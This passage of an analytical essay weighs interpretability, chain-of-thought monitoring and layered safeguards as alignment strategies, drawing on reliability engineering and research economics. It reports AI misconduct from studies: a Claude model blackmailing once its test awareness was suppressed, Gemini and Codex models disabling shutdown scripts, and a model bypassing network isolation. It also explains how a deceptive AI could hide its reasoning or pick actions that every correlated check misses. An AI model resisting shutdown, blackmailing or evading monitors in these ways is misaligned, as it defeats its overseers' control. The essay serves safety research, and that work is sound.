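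In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for the pivot using the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests. The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They did this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract while the model runs. One way to make such a vector is to record the model's activity on two prompts that differ mainly in the idea of interest and take the difference. The most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the years of effort that had gone into them.

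This is the best example of interpretability researchers repairing a safety test that had stopped working, and they did it with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But the 8% figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the vector may have carried some idea of misbehavior along with the idea of a test, and so caused part of the behavior it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team didn't think this had happened but called it an important possibility to check. The figure could be too low because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, which was one of the behaviors they were looking for. The measured rate therefore depends on which vector they choose, and nobody has an independent figure to compare it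 with.

The team's other main example used no interpretability tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. When the team added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

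Nanda and his colleagues once believed that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that don't. They now think that either kind can mislead, and that rigor comes from testing an explanation in several ways. They still call reverse-engineering one bet among several, though they disagree among themselves about how much of the field should pursue it. They say, in effect, that they are giving up the goal of complete reverse-engineering but still aim to make advanced AI go well.

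Doubts about reliability alone don't justify the team's advice on where an additional researcher should work, because a technique with a small chance of becoming reliable could still deserve a lot of effort if success would be valuable enough. The team's other reasons are that useful work is available now, that quick feedback speeds up research, and that advanced AI may arrive within a few years.

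### Those who did not move

Amodei had called for more interpretability work a month before Nanda's post, and the OpenAI interpretability researcher mentioned earlier defended the ambitious version of the field the same week as the pivot. Both expected more from future progress than Nanda did, and neither misread the evidence, since the negative results came from a few tools on a few tasks.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to critics such as Segerie that anyone who claims interpretability hardly ever leads to safer AI has to rule out most of the ways the future could go, while a defender needs only to describe a plausible future in which it helps. This is a fair reply to Segerie's strongest claims, but it has less force against Nanda, who agrees that interpretability helps and doubts only that it will become reliable.

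The sharper objection is that the pragmatic approach will never produce understanding, because it does not reward researchers for gaining it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that looking inside models takes extra work, yet researchers who do it must now compete with simple methods that skip that work. The projects that beat the simple methods will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. A field that wants both better results and better understanding will therefore end up pursuing the results. If a keystone technique does require deep understanding, the pivot makes it less likely that anyone will find one.

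Nanda's team has a partial answer, since a proxy task can also test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model refuses a request can predict which change to the model's internal activity will make it comply, then test the prediction. The auditing game was also such a test. But these tasks favor explanations that prove useful within weeks, while the understanding that Hubinger and Amodei wanted might take years to show any benefit.

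Even a task that suits the approach can stop measuring what matters. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains something like "I should lie now." It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss real strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep attacking their own measures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favorable review, criticizes the team for never explaining how anyone would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal. This gap is especially serious for work on deception, because a model that deceives its testers is one thing that would make a task stop tracking the goal.

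Jack Lindsey, who led the Sonnet 4.5 work at Anthropic, takes a middle position. His team of five usually starts with an interesting behavior, tries many things until it understands what is happening, and uses measurable tasks mostly as a check at the end. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's approach works partly because his group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find.

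### Putting a model's activity into words

In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a tool called NLA that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. A person can read its output without first learning what thousands of directions mean. It picked up signs that a model knew it was being tested when the model had not said so, the problem that had spoiled the Sonnet 4.5 tests.

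The researchers also tested the tool on the model from the auditing game. AI agents with the tool traced the root cause of the model's misbehavior more effectively than agents without it. The agents with the tool could succeed without seeing the documents that had planted the goal. That removes the most obvious weakness of the original game, although the test still used one model with a deliberately introduced flaw.

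These results suggest that the tool is useful, which is all the researchers claimed. They described it as a complement to existing methods and listed its limitations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* emphasizes two of them. Nobody can trace which part of the internal activity produced a given sentence, and the part of the tool that writes the sentences can make things up. A false sentence may be more dangerous than an unexplained number, because a fluent account of a model's thoughts sounds convincing whether or not it is true. An auditor can use a suspicious sentence as a lead and check it by other means. But when the output contains nothing suspicious, the auditor has no lead, so the problem of proving a negative remains.

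### Reading the model's own reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring has become the main alternative to interpretability for finding bad intentions in models, and critics of interpretability have long preferred it. Segerie argued in 2023 that the first AI systems as capable as people could not plan anything as complicated as a takeover without writing much of it down. He estimated a chance of about 60% that models would reason in mostly readable text, while Fabien Roger, who had formulated the idea, estimated 20%. Hubinger was skeptical because a model might not write out its deception in a recognizable form.

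In 2025 Nanda ranked monitoring a model's written reasoning ahead of interpretability for the first very powerful systems. Written reasoning can mislead, but he argued that a model probably needs to write down its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability, so the important information is likely to appear there. The argument covers only hard tasks. The monitor would have nothing to read if a model could plan a small act of sabotage without writing anything down.

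A researcher who works on AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned) agreed with most of Nanda's post but objected to this part. He expected that the systems people most need to monitor might reason in "neuralese," an internal code that people can't read, and his group had designed its safeguards assuming that readable reasoning would be unavailable. Other commenters thought neuralese might still be partly readable with the right tools. In that case interpretability would become more important when people could no longer monitor models by reading their reasoning directly. Google DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but thinks nobody knows enough about their future design to study it productively yet.

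In July 2025, advocates of chain-of-thought monitoring called it "fragile". Developers can weaken it unintentionally, for instance by letting automated graders see the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become less effective on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, which many people already used. This was about 16 months after Nanda had judged monitoring more promising than the methods of his own field, interpretability.

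## Whether layers fail independently

Several imperfect defenses protect people well only if they miss different cases. Researchers can put a number on how much two layers overlap. If layer 1 misses a share p₁ of harmful cases and layer 2 misses a share p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the chance that both layers miss if they are independent, and the rest of the formula corrects for overlap. φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 when a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 1 when both layers miss exactly the same cases, and negative when each layer tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is exact for any two layers that check the same cases, whatever the reason for the overlap.

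If both layers miss 10% of cases, they jointly miss 1% when φ is 0, 1.9% when φ is 0.1, and 5.5% when φ is 0.5. Even at 0.5 the second layer is useful, because it catches 45% of what the first one lets through.

A small correlation between layers raises the combined failure rate by a larger factor when each layer rarely fails. Two independent layers that each miss one case in a thousand would together miss one in a million. If φ is 0.1, they miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. Two independent layers that each stopped 97% of attempted catastrophes would meet Nanda's rough standard of 99.9%. With φ at 0.1, they would let through nearly four times as many as the standard allows. Roughly independent layers are therefore not enough for a very reliable stack.

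### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with a method called N-version programming. Several people write the same program without consulting one another, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately does not guarantee this. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. A high θ means that x is a difficult input. If two of these people, chosen at random, each write a version, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

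(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, the versions will fail together more often than that product implies, even though their authors shared nothing.

The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Suppose 90% of harmful acts are easy to spot and 10% are hard, and a check misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Overall it misses 10%. Two such checks, built separately, would both miss 3.25% of acts, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. This corresponds to a φ of 0.25. Ten such checks would all miss about one act in 4,000, compared with one in ten billion if they were independent. After the first few checks, nearly all the remaining acts are hard to spot, and each new check catches only 45% of them.

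In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Every program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

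This produced 27 programs. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million more random cases and compared its answers with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed. If the programs had failed independently, each on 1% of cases (a higher rate than any of them had), the chance of seeing even one case with eight failures in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000.

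The students gave Knight and Leveson surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so it doesn't show how much overlap to expect elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use the method with care and include shared errors when they estimate its reliability. Some of its supporters had been much less careful, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail from hobbyists, on the theory that voting would make up for lower quality.

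Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns versions that come from one pool of programmers. Layers that work in different ways may do badly on different cases, and together they can then miss less than multiplication predicts. Suppose harmful acts come in two equally common types. One check misses 2% of the first type and 18% of the second, and another check has the opposite weakness. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36%, compared with the 1% that multiplication predicts. Supporters of layered defense need layers like these, so it matters how different the available alignment techniques are.

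### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They posted the comparison in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Three of the techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and debate. The others are:

- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than the supervisor's own flawed answers.
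- **Representation engineering:** Researchers find the pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Iterated amplification:** A person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do. The AIs then learn from the combined result, and the cycle repeats with harder tasks.
- **Scientist AI:** This proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

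Earlier sections covered most of the seven conditions, but not emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many unrelated areas. In the table below, "prone" means Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable to the condition, and a dash means they did not.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
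|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | – | – | – | unclear | – | prone | prone |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | unclear | – |
| Strong deceptive tendencies appear early in training | prone | prone | prone | – | prone | – | – |
| AI systems collude with one another | – | prone | prone | prone | – | unclear | – |
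| Emergent misalignment | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | – | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | – | – |
| Alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | prone |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization take the fewest resources to use, and five of the seven conditions threaten all three. They differ only on collusion, because training on human feedback involves no second AI to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to how the techniques work. All three adjust a model that has already learned to predict text, and all three depend on a person or AI being able to judge its work. A laboratory that combines them therefore gets much less backup than three independent layers would provide.

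Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. At least one of them escapes each condition in the table except dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai want much more research on combining them. The table makes this pair look a little too good, because cost works differently from the other conditions. If debate is too expensive, developers won't use it, however cheap representation engineering is.

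The table also conflicts with the accompanying text in several places, and the published version did not correct them. Both the table and the detailed discussion list dangerous generalization as a failure mode for representation engineering, and the discussion calls it a key one. But the conclusions describe the technique as vulnerable to deception and not to the other problems that affect debate, which include dangerous generalization. The table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The text names very high capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has only a question mark there.

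The conflict over iterated amplification affects the recommendations. Dung and Mai call iterated amplification and Scientist AI promising because they have the fewest failure modes. But if the text is right, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

The table records the judgment of two people, who call it "highly exploratory and uncertain." A mark means only that a technique has a real chance of failing under some condition, so the marks aren't enough to calculate φ. Two techniques with the same mark might still fail on different models or tasks, and two with no marks in common might fail together because some tasks are hard for both.

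Dung and Mai's main advice, to value layers that fail in different cases even if they are somewhat less accurate, does not depend on the table. Suppose that an existing layer misses 10% of cases and a laboratory can add one of two others. Candidate A misses 5%, but its misses correlate with the existing layer's (φ = 0.5). Candidate B misses 20%, and its misses are independent. The existing layer and A together miss 3.8% of cases, while the existing layer and B together miss 2%, so B is the better addition although it misses four times as many cases as A. If B missed 40%, however, it and the existing layer would together miss 4%, and A would be slightly better. A laboratory therefore needs an estimate of φ before it can follow the advice.

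### Measuring the overlap between checks on AI agents

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, estimated φ for checks that developers already use. An AI agent can delete a database or leak a password in one step, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang assembled 1,119 labeled sample actions, including 560 that a check ought to block. One check was a rule layer of 174 text patterns, which involves no AI. The others were four AI judges, chat models from two companies that read each proposed action and gave a verdict. The sample actions were fixed in advance, and no attacker adapted them to the checks.

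Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If they were independent, they would both miss about 1.1%, or six actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. Putting the exact shares into the formula gives

0.0518 = 0.0111 + φ × 0.0943

so φ is about 0.43. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time.

Yang also converts the result into an equivalent number of independent layers. If n independent layers each missed 10.5%, together they would miss 0.105ⁿ, which equals 0.052 when n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent layer of the same quality would have added.

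The rule layer was less accurate than either judge and missed 13.4% of dangerous actions. But the rule layer and one of the judges missed only seven of the same actions, slightly fewer than the eight expected if their misses were independent. By Yang's measure, the pair was worth about two independent layers.

Other pairs gave similar results. Two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth between 1.8 and 2.1. The figures depend on how Yang counts cases that a check refers to a person for review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Changing how referrals are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time the judge looked better when they counted as catches. Referrals add protection only if someone is there to review them.

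On the stricter count, which treats a referral as a miss, all four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rule layer with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. Misses by judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as misses by judges from the same company, and a fifth judge from a third company fitted this pattern. Earlier studies cited by Yang also found that models from different companies often make the same errors.

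Yang then tested the rule layer with an extra pack of rules for cloud computing, which cut the layer's own misses from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But when Yang combined the improved layer with any three of the judges, the stack let through exactly the same actions as before. All four judges had already caught nearly all the actions that the new rules caught. The rule layer's miss rate fell while the joint miss rate stayed the same, so φ rose.

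*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Yang found that even a very poor layer can help. A simple list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that groups of three judges had missed. A laboratory that ranks techniques by how well each works alone could therefore put effort into improvements that don't make the whole system safer.

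Yang's evidence that AI judges overlap is stronger than the evidence that rules and judges are independent. The overlap between judges reappeared when Yang collected their verdicts again with fixed model versions. But the rule layer came from Yang's own earlier project and had an advantage on Yang's samples, because its developers had tuned it on one of the three sets of actions and patched it after seeing failures on another. On the third set, which covers areas the rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions.

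Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky commands that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them, and the failures of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. In the main results, Yang detected no correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but even with 560 dangerous actions, a formal test could not rule out a moderate one.

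It is also unclear why the judges overlap. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the overlap came from some actions being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The estimate depended on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang counted referrals. The rest might come from a weakness the judges share or from difficulty the measure missed.

### When the AI chooses the cases

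A deceptive AI would wait for a situation in which it expected every check to fail, rather than work through a fixed list of sample actions. Studies with an active adversary are closer to this situation. One of them, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), could not show that any pair of safeguards around two older models was more diverse than repeated runs of a single test.

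Some of Yang's findings probably carry over to alignment techniques. Checks that work in similar ways are likely to share failures, and their individual scores don't show how much those failures overlap. Bowman's plan, for example, calls for about six good checks on each model, but if the same kind of AI system carries out several of them, they may be equivalent to far fewer than six independent checks. Yang's four judges were equivalent to about 1.65 independent judges on the stricter count. That figure comes from a different task, so it is only a reason to measure the overlap among alignment checks.

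The joint miss rates do not carry over to an AI that deliberately picks actions both layers miss. The rule layer and the judge missed the same seven of 560 dangerous actions, so together they would stop almost 99% of actions chosen at random from the list, but none if the AI knew those seven and chose only from them. Yang warns developers not to treat a pair worth two layers as protection against an adversary that targets the cases both layers miss. Against such an adversary, the pair's protection depends on whether any joint gaps exist and how easily the adversary can find them.

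*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favor of layers, accepts that a powerful misaligned AI might break every defense at once, making their failures perfectly correlated. The post argues that this won't happen in practice because the AI does not know exactly which defenses are in place. This is a good reason to keep some checks secret, since an AI that has to guess where the gaps are will probably be caught if it guesses wrong, and that risk may deter it.

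But the advantage may not last. Laboratories publish many of their methods, and recent models can often recognize a test. Bowman's cycle of testing and retraining also tends to favor models whose problems the checks miss, even if those models know nothing about the checks. Secrecy would also help little if a superintelligence could defeat any defenses, as Yudkowsky expects.

Deception can also make layers fail together even when they work in quite different ways. Suppose that 10% of misaligned models are deceptive. Two checks each miss 5% of the ordinary misaligned models and 80% of the deceptive ones, and within each group their misses are independent. Each check misses 12.5% overall. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss 1.6% of misaligned models, but they actually both miss 6.6%, and 97% of the models that get past both are deceptive. Developers who tried the checks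 only on ordinary misaligned models would find a joint miss rate of 0.25% and no correlation, because their sample would leave out the deceptive models that cause the overlap.

Layers that don't depend on judging a model's aims may avoid some of this overlap. The closest equivalents to Yang's rule layer are probably access limits and sandboxes, which block certain actions whatever the model intends. They have their own causes of failure, such as the configuration error that let one of OpenAI's models bypass its network isolation in September 2026. But a capable deceptive model could look for configuration errors while hiding its aims, so these failures may not be fully independent either.

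It is less clear whether interpretability fails independently of the other techniques. Nanda's case for it as one layer among several is strongest if its errors are uncorrelated with those of behavioral tests. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result offers some support, since steering exposed misbehavior that the ordinary tests had missed. Dung and Mai also cite Nanda's view approvingly, because representation engineering, their example of an interpretability method, has different weaknesses from the other techniques.

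But Dung and Mai list deception as one of representation engineering's two weaknesses. Developers apply the method after a model has gained its abilities, so a model that became deceptive early might be able to trick it. They add that training a model with the method could teach the model to deceive more effectively. Interpretability could therefore be nearly independent of behavioral tests for ordinary faults but strongly correlated with them for deception, the failure for which people most want a second check.

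Researchers could test directly whether layers fail independently. Anthropic's auditing game used one model with a planted goal, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Researchers could instead build 100 models with different hidden goals and train them to conceal those goals. One team would examine the models with only behavioral tests and another with only interpretability tools, without sharing results. If each team missed 30 models, independence would predict that both missed about nine of the same ones. If both missed the same 20, the correlation between their misses (φ) would be about 0.52, and interpretability would catch only 10 of the 30 models that behavioral tests missed, compared with 70 of 100 overall.

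With 100 models, the researchers could detect an overlap that large but could not rule out a small one, and small correlations matter when the aim is very high reliability. Planted deception may also be easier to find than deception that arises in ordinary training. A low φ would support using interpretability as a second check on today's models, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models got better at hiding their aims.

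## When concentrating research on one technique pays

When layers of defense miss the same cases, each new layer adds little, and researchers might do more good by helping to find one technique with wide coverage than by building another layer. That depends partly on how much extra researchers improve a technique's chances of success, and on how much time is left to change course. Economists and philosophers of science have worked on these questions since the 1950s, usually with aircraft, chemistry or medicine in mind.

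### Several attempts at once, or one after another

An air force that wants a new fighter can back one design or pay for prototypes of several. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the case for several clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Alignment clearly meets the first two conditions and probably meets the third, since a research project on one technique usually costs far less than training a leading model.

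*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype costs the air force $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that tests show the design to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built in parallel, the air force spends more at the start, but the chance that at least one design is good rises to 64%, and the expected total falls to $88 million and about 51 months. With three, the expected total is about $91 million and 46 months, which is the best choice if each month of delay costs $1 million.

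Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one at a time. If the air force builds up to three prototypes in turn, stopping once one is good enough, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected wait rises to 65.7 months. If delay costs $1 million a month, building three prototypes at once is still about $9 million better overall. Trying up to three designs in turn beats every parallel plan only if delay costs less than about half a million dollars a month.

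To save time, the leaders of the American atomic bomb project initially supported five ways of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but within a year the project had canceled its centrifuge plant because the method proved unworkable at the time. If the project had backed only one method in 1941, it might have chosen centrifuges.

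Nelson's air force ultimately needs only one aircraft, so it builds extra prototypes as a hedge, not to use them all together. The same reasoning applies to people who want a single main alignment technique. ARC's search for a way to elicit latent knowledge, Hubinger's transparency tools and OpenAI's automated researcher were different candidates, so even someone who rejects layered defense entirely would have a reason to fund all three.

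According to Scherer, a sponsor should support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Both conditions hold for alignment on most accounts. But the approaches need not all start together. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance that at least one works within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period and gradually increases to 17 in the last, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

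### Starting with the long shot

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) offers better theoretical support for favoring a keystone technique. In one example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one of two new processes. Research on "alpha" costs 15, takes one period, and leads to savings of either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Research on "omega" costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of leading to savings of 240, but otherwise leads to none. The interest rate is 10% per period.

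The best plan tries omega first and is worth 56.3, while the best plan that starts with alpha is worth 55.9, even though alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, the company has lost some time and money but can still develop alpha.

Weitzman turns this into a general rule. Each option has a "reservation price," the guaranteed reward that would leave someone indifferent between taking it and paying to try the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best result so far beats the reservation price of everything untried. If an option costs c and pays R with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing, its reservation price (ignoring interest) is

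R − c/p

Suppose a keystone technique would be worth 90, has a 10% chance of working and costs 2 to try. A more ordinary technique would be worth 40, has a 60% chance of working and also costs 2. Their expected values after costs are 7 and 22, but their reservation prices are 70 and about 37. The keystone should therefore be tried first, despite its lower expected value. These figures are invented, and trying the keystone first raises the total expected value only from 26.6 to 26.8.

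The rule depends on being able to turn to another option if the first fails. Weitzman warns that his model leaves out parallel research, what developing one option reveals about another, and binding deadlines. If the company in his example must decide after two periods, a failed attempt at omega leaves no time for alpha. Omega alone is then worth 19.7, alpha alone 55.5, and developing both at once 55.9. A shortage of time therefore removes the reason to start with the long shot and favors either the safer option or parallel work.

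His searcher also keeps only the best result. But a laboratory that finds a keystone technique can go on using its older protections, and two partial defenses can be worth more together than either is alone. Stopping at the first success is therefore less useful, and each partial defense is worth more than if only one could be used.

### How many researchers a technique needs

The philosopher Philip Kitcher considered the same problem for a whole scientific community. In an example from Kitcher (1990), *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist a better chance, so every chemist uses them, and the structure is still unknown. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better to divide its chemists between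 the two methods.

To work out the best split, Kitcher describes how a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. In the simplest case the first researchers help most and later ones help less and less. If n people work on a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance the method would have with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to more people. Suppose there are N researchers and two methods with the same k, and only one of the methods can turn out to work. The best number to put on the more promising method is

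n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 researchers, k = 0.03, and two methods that would have a 60% and a 20% chance of success given unlimited effort, the formula assigns 68 people to the better method and 32 to the other. The chance that one of the methods succeeds is then 65%, compared with 57% if all 100 worked on the better one. With 36 researchers or fewer, however, everyone should work on the better method, because each of them adds more there than they would on the other. This agrees with OscarD's point that a funder with one researcher to assign may do best to concentrate.

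In Kitcher's second case, which has a threshold, the first few people achieve little, progress speeds up once enough have joined, and then it levels off. The best choice depends on how many people a method needs to reach its full potential. Suppose 100 researchers are available and the two methods have a 50% and a 40% chance of success at full potential. If each method needs 80 people to reach its potential, an even split gives a 62% chance of success, compared with 50% if everyone joins the better one, because 50 people are enough to get most of the way. If each method needs 150 people, an even split gives only 23%, and putting everyone on the better method gives 37%. A threshold therefore favors concentration only if it is high compared with the number of people available, which in Kitcher's model means that a method needs at least the whole workforce to reach its full potential.

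In the model, people can tell whether an answer is right once they have it. Chemists can do this with a proposed structure, but alignment researchers may not be able to tell whether a technique has made a very capable AI safe. A field that concentrated on one method could then stop too early, believing it had succeeded. A second method would give it another way to check the first.

Self-interest can improve the division of labor. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. Each researcher on a crowded method then has a small chance of winning, so some move to the less popular one. But if a method needs a minimum number of researchers to succeed, one person who moves to it achieves nothing. Kitcher's solution is the laboratory, whose director can move a whole group at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team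 did something similar when its members changed direction together.

### Leaving a technique too early

A field can also draw the wrong conclusion from early failures. In 1954 a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren first saw the bacterium in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

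Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who choose between two methods and learn about a method only when someone uses it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with doctors who prescribe either a familiar drug or a new one and tell some of their colleagues their results. If every doctor hears every result, a run of bad luck can persuade all of them to give up the better drug, and after that nobody gathers the evidence that would change their minds. When each doctor hears from only two others, the group learns more slowly but more often settles on the better drug.

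Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model under other conditions and found that the benefit of less communication nearly disappears when the problem is easier. Zollman had compared two drugs with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In groups of six, the benefit shrank to about 2 percentage points when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and to about zero at 53%. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that cutting communication is bad advice for real scientists, but that keeping a variety of approaches for a while helps across many versions of the model.

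Zollman advises keeping a variety of methods only for a while. When the scientists in his model were both poorly informed and very stubborn, some held on to the worse method for too long. In the 1920s and 1930s a few geologists kept working on continental drift, although physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks the community benefited from them, but that most geologists were also reasonable to work on something else.

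The disappointing results of 2025 in reverse-engineering neural networks came mainly from one tool, the sparse autoencoder. If everyone now leaves reverse-engineering, nobody will find out whether another tool would have done better. The field can benefit if a minority continues the work, even if most researchers are right to doubt that it will succeed.

### A worked example

None of these models describes layered defense, where the field uses several results together. An invented example can combine the two problems. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 80% without any defense and 5% if researchers find a keystone technique that works. If the keystone fails, the risk stays at 80%. When its chance of success is q, the average risk is

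80% − 75% × q

For the same effort, the field could build four layers that each miss half of the would-be catastrophes. If the layers fail independently, all four miss one in sixteen, and the risk falls to 5%. If all four miss a quarter, it falls to 20%. If they all miss the same half, the risk stays at 40%.

If the partial defenses fail independently, the main technique would need more than a 100% chance of success to beat them, which is impossible. If the defenses together miss a quarter of cases, the main technique needs a chance above 80%. Even if their failures coincide completely, which is the case least favorable to them, it needs more than 53%.

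The field can also split its effort, with half going to the keystone and half to two of the layers. Suppose that full effort gives the keystone a 60% chance of working, which is generous for most proposals. The result of the split depends on how far that chance falls when the effort is halved. It might fall only to 40% if returns diminish, but it might fall to 5% if the keystone needs a large minimum effort to work.

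The table below shows the remaining risk under each plan. In the middle column, the divided field's two layers together miss 36% of cases. In the last row, researchers start with the keystone, learn halfway through whether it will fail, and if so spend the rest of their effort on two layers.

| Plan | Layers independent | Four layers together miss a quarter | Layers fully coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
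| Four layers | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Everything on the keystone | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Half and half, diminishing returns | 14% | 19% | 26% |
| Half and half, high threshold | 19% | 28% | 38% |
| Keystone first, with early warning of failure | 11% | 15% | 19% |

Four layers are the best plan only if they are independent. Concentrating on the keystone and hoping it works is never the best plan in the table, but it beats both four layers and a divided effort when the layers are fully coupled and the keystone has a high threshold. Starting with the keystone does best in the other two columns, as Weitzman's rule would suggest, but only because the researchers notice the failure in time, and without that warning they are back at 35%.

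The example understates the case for the keystone in one way, because it assumes that a field which concentrates has nothing to fall back on. Developers can keep using access limits, sandboxes and other existing protections. If these cut the risk to 40% when the keystone fails, the keystone needs only a 57% chance of working to beat layers that together miss a quarter. If the layers are fully coupled, any chance above zero is enough.

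The example also overstates the value of mixed plans because it assumes the layers work as well when the keystone fails as when it succeeds. A deceptive AI that can hide its aims from interpretability tools might also be good at hiding them from the people who test its behavior. The layers would then be almost fully coupled when the field needed them, and the figures in the right-hand column would be the relevant ones.

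### Which conditions hold in alignment

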